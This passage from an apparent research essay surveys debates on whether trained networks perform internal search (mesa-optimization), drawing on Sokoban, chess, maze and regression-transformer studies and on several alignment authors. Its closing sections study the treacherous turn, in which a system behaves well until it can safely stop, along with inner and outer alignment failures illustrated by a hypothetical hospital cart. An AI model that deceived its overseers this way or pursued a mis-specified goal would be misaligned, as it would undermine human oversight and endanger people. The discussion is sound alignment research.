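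A hand-written route planner passes all four tests because its programmer kept the list of routes, the measure of length and the loop that tries more routes separate. Training may or may not produce the same separation. *Searching for Search* (Kees and janus) gives a reason to expect some: when many parts of a network depend on one another, most changes to the weights break something, so gradient descent may favor self-contained modules. The table has no clear "yes" under scoring or exchange, which is weak evidence against this, but half of the entries in those two columns are "unknown".

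Some of the negative entries could also be wrong, because a search need not compare complete solutions. Kees and janus point out that chess masters remember a board as a few familiar groups of pieces, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A player can also look for threats that any good move must answer. Suppose a position has 32 legal moves and only four of them answer a threat. Choosing one move from the 32 takes 5 bits of information. Recognizing the threat supplies 3 of those bits, which leaves 2 for comparing moves. A probe that looks for a list of candidate moves would miss the 3 bits that come from recognizing the threat.

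Researchers' failure to find plan values in the Sokoban network may be another example, because they looked for the critic's estimates and not for the strength of paths.

### A fact about the mechanism

Hubinger and colleagues hold that a system either is or isn't an optimizer, depending on the algorithm it runs. They contrast plants, which only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, with humans, whose behavior also comes from goal-directed optimization. On this view, a system that consists mostly of heuristics is still an optimizer if it contains a search.

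Filan agrees that the answer depends on the system's internals. In his review of his own post, *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, he says his research starts from the view that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

Neither position comes with a precise definition, but much can be settled without one. In the addition circuit, no score affects which hour the network considers next, and anyone can check this in the weights. In Sokoban, researchers know roughly how paths grow and compete, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether the word "score" covers path strength, and a better definition would help there. In chess, nobody knows whether Leela estimates how well each line turns out and chooses accordingly, and a better definition would not help answer that.

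### The grandmaster with one second to move

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, doubt that researchers will find a distinct search module in current networks. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for a proper tree search and relies on heuristics, but years of slower calculation shaped those heuristics. They expect a network to contain a similarly messy stack of heuristics, with pieces of optimization among them.

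Their argument is mainly about space. A network with *n* layers could run at most about *n* steps of a tree search, and they expect heuristics to make better use of those layers. A feed-forward network also can't run the same layer twice, so it would have to learn the same procedure again in each layer that needs it. They allow that one layer could propose moves and a later one evaluate them, because the layers of a transformer all add to a shared running record.

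They conclude that mesa-optimization comes in degrees, with GPT-2 doing a little and GPT-3 a little more, and that no threshold separates networks that do it from networks that don't. In their view, asking whether transformers "truly" do it is not meaningful. They care about whether a system can make long-term plans with catastrophic results. By that standard, they describe a range from language models that reason step by step in text, to models with a memory to plan in, to a system that simulates large parts of the world and searches over the simulations.

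### Checking the predictions

Hobbhahn and Peigné make predictions that experiments could refute, which is unusual in this debate. One concerns the *knapsack problem*, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, item A weighs 6 and is worth 12, and items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 9. A simple heuristic takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. It picks A, which leaves no room for B or C, so the total is 12. The best choice is B and C, worth 18. Dynamic programming, a standard exact method, finds this choice by working out the best total for every whole-kilogram limit from 0 to 10 and updating those totals as it considers each item.

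They predict that a network trained on such problems will use heuristics that share some aspects of the exact method, rather than rediscover the method itself. They expect the same of networks that solve mazes or play chess. They also predict that a general model such as GPT-3 will use different circuits for chess and Go, although one tree search could handle both.

The chess results fit the prediction of "heuristics that have aspects of the optimization procedure", since Leela's look-ahead is uneven across positions in a way that a tree search would not be. But the prediction is easy to satisfy because that phrase describes almost anything short of a textbook algorithm, and the chess results could have refuted it only by showing that Leela runs such an algorithm.

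The Sokoban network applies the same small set of kernels round after round, extending and pruning paths. This is roughly what they expected networks not to do, and it is close to their own description of a "clean" algorithm, which "applies the same simple step over and over again". The maze network also repeats one local rule, and its output matches a known algorithm almost perfectly. They say that more recurrence would mean rethinking all of their arguments. Both networks are recurrent, so neither result refutes those arguments.

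The contrast between chess and Sokoban is what we would expect from the argument about space. The Sokoban network can reuse its weights and learned a repeated procedure, while the chess network can't and learned a patchwork. This is only one comparison, though, and the two networks also differ in their game and their training. Training a feed-forward network and a recurrent one on the same puzzles would be a better test.

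The regression transformers fit Hobbhahn and Peigné's view least well. Von Oswald and colleagues found that several layers of these feed-forward networks together behave like several steps of one optimization method, which is the kind of repetition Hobbhahn and Peigné thought too wasteful to learn. The evidence comes from artificial tasks and is weaker for deeper networks, so it shows that such repetition is possible, but not that it is common.

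### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge proposes a different pair of terms in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A *direct* optimizer works out the best answer to each problem when it meets the problem. An *amortized* optimizer learns a function from example problems and good answers, and then evaluates that function on new problems. In simplified notation, with U for the value of an answer *a* to a problem *x*:

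direct: a\*(x) = argmax over a of U(a, x)

amortized: θ\* = argmin over θ of E[ D(f_θ(x), a\*(x)) ]

Here f_θ is the learned function and D measures how far its output is from a good answer. The direct optimizer repeats the upper calculation for every problem, while the amortized optimizer does the lower calculation once, during training, and then returns f_θ(x) for each problem.

The name comes from spreading an initial computation over many later uses. Suppose that solving a problem directly takes 1,000 units of computation, that training needs 1,000 solved examples, and that the trained function then takes 1 unit per problem. Solving the examples takes a million units, and the trained function saves 999 units on each later problem. Ignoring the computation used by training itself, the savings match the initial million units after about 1,001 problems.

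With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best answer, while an amortized optimizer would model the answers in its training data as accurately as possible, including their mistakes. The chess transformer trained on Stockfish's 50-millisecond estimates would, at best, reproduce those estimates, which Stockfish could improve by searching longer.

Many strong systems combine direct optimization with a learned function. Programs like AlphaGo use a learned policy to guide a tree search. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post, notes that direct optimization can also produce better data for the learned function. Leela's training does both. Millidge thinks that people are hybrids too, acting on habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

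In these terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether training an amortized function can produce a direct optimizer inside it. Millidge is unsure but thinks it might, because the best way to predict the answer to some problems is to solve them. He thinks the main obstacles are the fixed number of layers and the lack of recurrence. He also distinguishes search within one forward pass from search across several, where a model passes information to itself through the text it writes. Evidence from language models supports this distinction, since search is easy to see in written reasoning but hard to find within a single pass.

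This scheme is weakest in its account of new inputs, because "amortized" covers both stacks of heuristics and compact rules, which behave very differently outside the training data. Millidge expects an amortized system to stay close to its past behavior, because current networks can't generalize arbitrarily far from their data. That is reasonable for a stack of heuristics, but a compact rule can generalize much further. For example, a maze network trained on 9×9 mazes solves most 201×201 mazes without comparing routes.

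### Search that accepts many objectives

Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defines search by its inputs and outputs. A general-purpose search takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Comparing the plan with the goal shows whether the search works, but the search doesn't have to find the plan by proposing whole plans and scoring them.

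His example is a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen stores nearby first looks for a free hour, then picks a store close to where they will be then. If they are buying frozen food, they choose an hour just before going home. They solve an easier problem that ignores most of the constraints and use the answer to narrow down the full one, without ever listing complete trips and comparing them. The same trick works in a maze. If you ignore the walls, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a useful guide to which passages to explore first.

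Such shortcuts depend on the surroundings more than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar can start with their free hours whether they are planning a shopping trip or a visit to the cinema. A search that breaks problems into smaller ones also has to accept a new goal for each of them. Wentworth therefore expects training on varied problems to favor a search procedure that can take different goals, since one procedure is more compact than many. Vendrov had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for search, but Wentworth's argument persuaded him to take learned search more seriously despite the computation it requires. He thinks the part about smaller problems applies only to recurrent networks, because a transformer can't call the same procedure again within a forward pass.

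Vendrov and Wentworth still disagree about what search is. Vendrov calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. In the comments under his post, he gives the example of Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. It works on any such system but never considers an alternative, so he finds it strange to call it search, though he thinks Wentworth's description would include it. Conversely, a chess program may examine thousands of positions and be useless for anything but chess. So even for programs that people fully understand, testing whether a program considers candidates and testing whether its objective can be exchanged can give different results.

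By Wentworth's standard, none of the narrow networks in the table has shown general-purpose search. The Sokoban network accepts new boards, but researchers haven't given it a new goal. The reasoning that language models write out comes much closer to meeting the standard, because a prompt can set the goal.

### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process can try out many options and only its final choice matters, while a controller gets one path through the world and every action along it counts. He orders examples of control by how much they resemble agents: bottle caps, thermostats, plants, guided missiles and chess programs. Only the chess program contains a selection process, since it searches through possible moves before it plays one. Demski thinks that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program in this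 ordering.

Control also occurs inside selection. A search can't recover the time it spends evaluating an option, so a good search has to choose well which option to evaluate next. Demski tries several ways of drawing an exact line between selection and control and finds a counterexample or a gap in each. He suspects that the terms may describe ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system, and says he remains somewhat confused.

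The distinction between selection and control helps clarify the CoinRun agent. Its behavior shows that it is an effective controller, but it is unknown whether it performs any selection internally. Demski uses the terms *mesa-search* and *mesa-control* for selection and control in trained networks. A mesa-controller can respond to feedback and persistently pursue the wrong target even if it has no plan.

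### Do intermediate cases erase the difference?

Suppose that a delivery program knows *k* routes to a destination and takes the shortest one that is open. If each route is open half the time, independently of the others, the program gets through 50 percent of the time with one route, 75 percent with two, 97 percent with five and 99.9 percent with ten. No single added route turns an unreliable program into a reliable one, but a program with ten routes is much more reliable than a program with one. Anyone who wanted to stop the deliveries would need to know how many routes the program had.

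One step in the series, from one route to two, differs in kind from the rest because the program then needs a way to choose between routes. So the amount of search can vary continuously even if a program either makes a comparison or doesn't.

The grandmaster example also supports the distinction. Hobbhahn and Peigné say that the player's quick move approximates the result of optimization, but that the player is not optimizing when making it. They thus treat carrying out a search as different from having learned from one. The difference would show if the familiar move lost in this position, because the player could discover that in ten minutes but probably not in one second.

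Internal search could develop abruptly even if the concept is blurry. Hobbhahn and Peigné hope for a gradual increase, which would give researchers time to study mesa-optimization while it is still weak, though they admit that behavior could change abruptly. Wentworth thinks that capabilities could rise quickly if a system that already had many useful heuristics learned general-purpose search. The cases don't settle whether the change would be gradual. The clock-addition circuit formed gradually, but accuracy on new sums stayed low and then jumped, so gradual internal change would not guarantee a gradual change in what a system can do.

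### What the classification changes for a narrow system

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, commented on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that he cares only somewhat about how much mesa-optimization a network does. He would rather know "what kinds of cognitive work is being done, and how, and towards what ends". This is mostly good advice for a narrowly trained system, though knowing whether the system searches helps answer some of those questions.

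A hypothetical network steers delivery carts around a hospital. Its developers reward only quick arrival. During training, the door to the operating rooms is always locked. One day the door is open, and the shortest route goes through it.

A network that had memorized its turns would ignore the door. A network that compared routes would send the cart through, but so might one that followed a fixed rule such as "take the open door nearest to the destination". So even if we know that the network doesn't search, we can't predict that it will keep to its old routes. Vendrov's intuition is that, among equally capable systems, those that search are more likely to fail catastrophically in new conditions, but none of the seven cases tests this.

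The classification also affects what developers can inspect. If the cart network had a separate part that scored routes, developers might find that it counted only travel time and see the problem before the door was open. With a fixed rule, they would have to work out the rule's consequences. But a network that searches doesn't necessarily have an objective that anyone can read. The Sokoban network usually chooses short routes, but an inspector looking for a stored penalty on distance would not find one.

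A replaceable objective would let developers add a large penalty for passing the operating rooms, but it could also let an intruder make the carts block the exits. Wentworth's point about shortcuts applies here, since whatever the network has learned about corridors and doors would serve either goal, though it would not help the network plan anything it doesn't represent. For narrow systems, this limit on subject matter may protect people more than the absence of search does. It offers less protection when developers build a narrow service on a general language model.

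The absence of search would most ease the worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. Demski thinks a controller without search could be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident of this. Such a plan would also require the system to represent the people overseeing it, and the Sokoban studies, for example, found no such representation.

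Hubinger and colleagues suggest that preventing mesa-optimizers might avoid the *inner alignment problem*, a gap between the mesa-objective and the training objective. That would not rule out failures like the CoinRun agent's, which can arise without search. More varied training data reduced those failures. In the hospital example, the reward itself is wrong, so the cart would still drive through the operating rooms even if its network's weights fixed its objective permanently and no input could redirect it. This is an *outer alignment problem*, a gap between the training objective and what people wanted.
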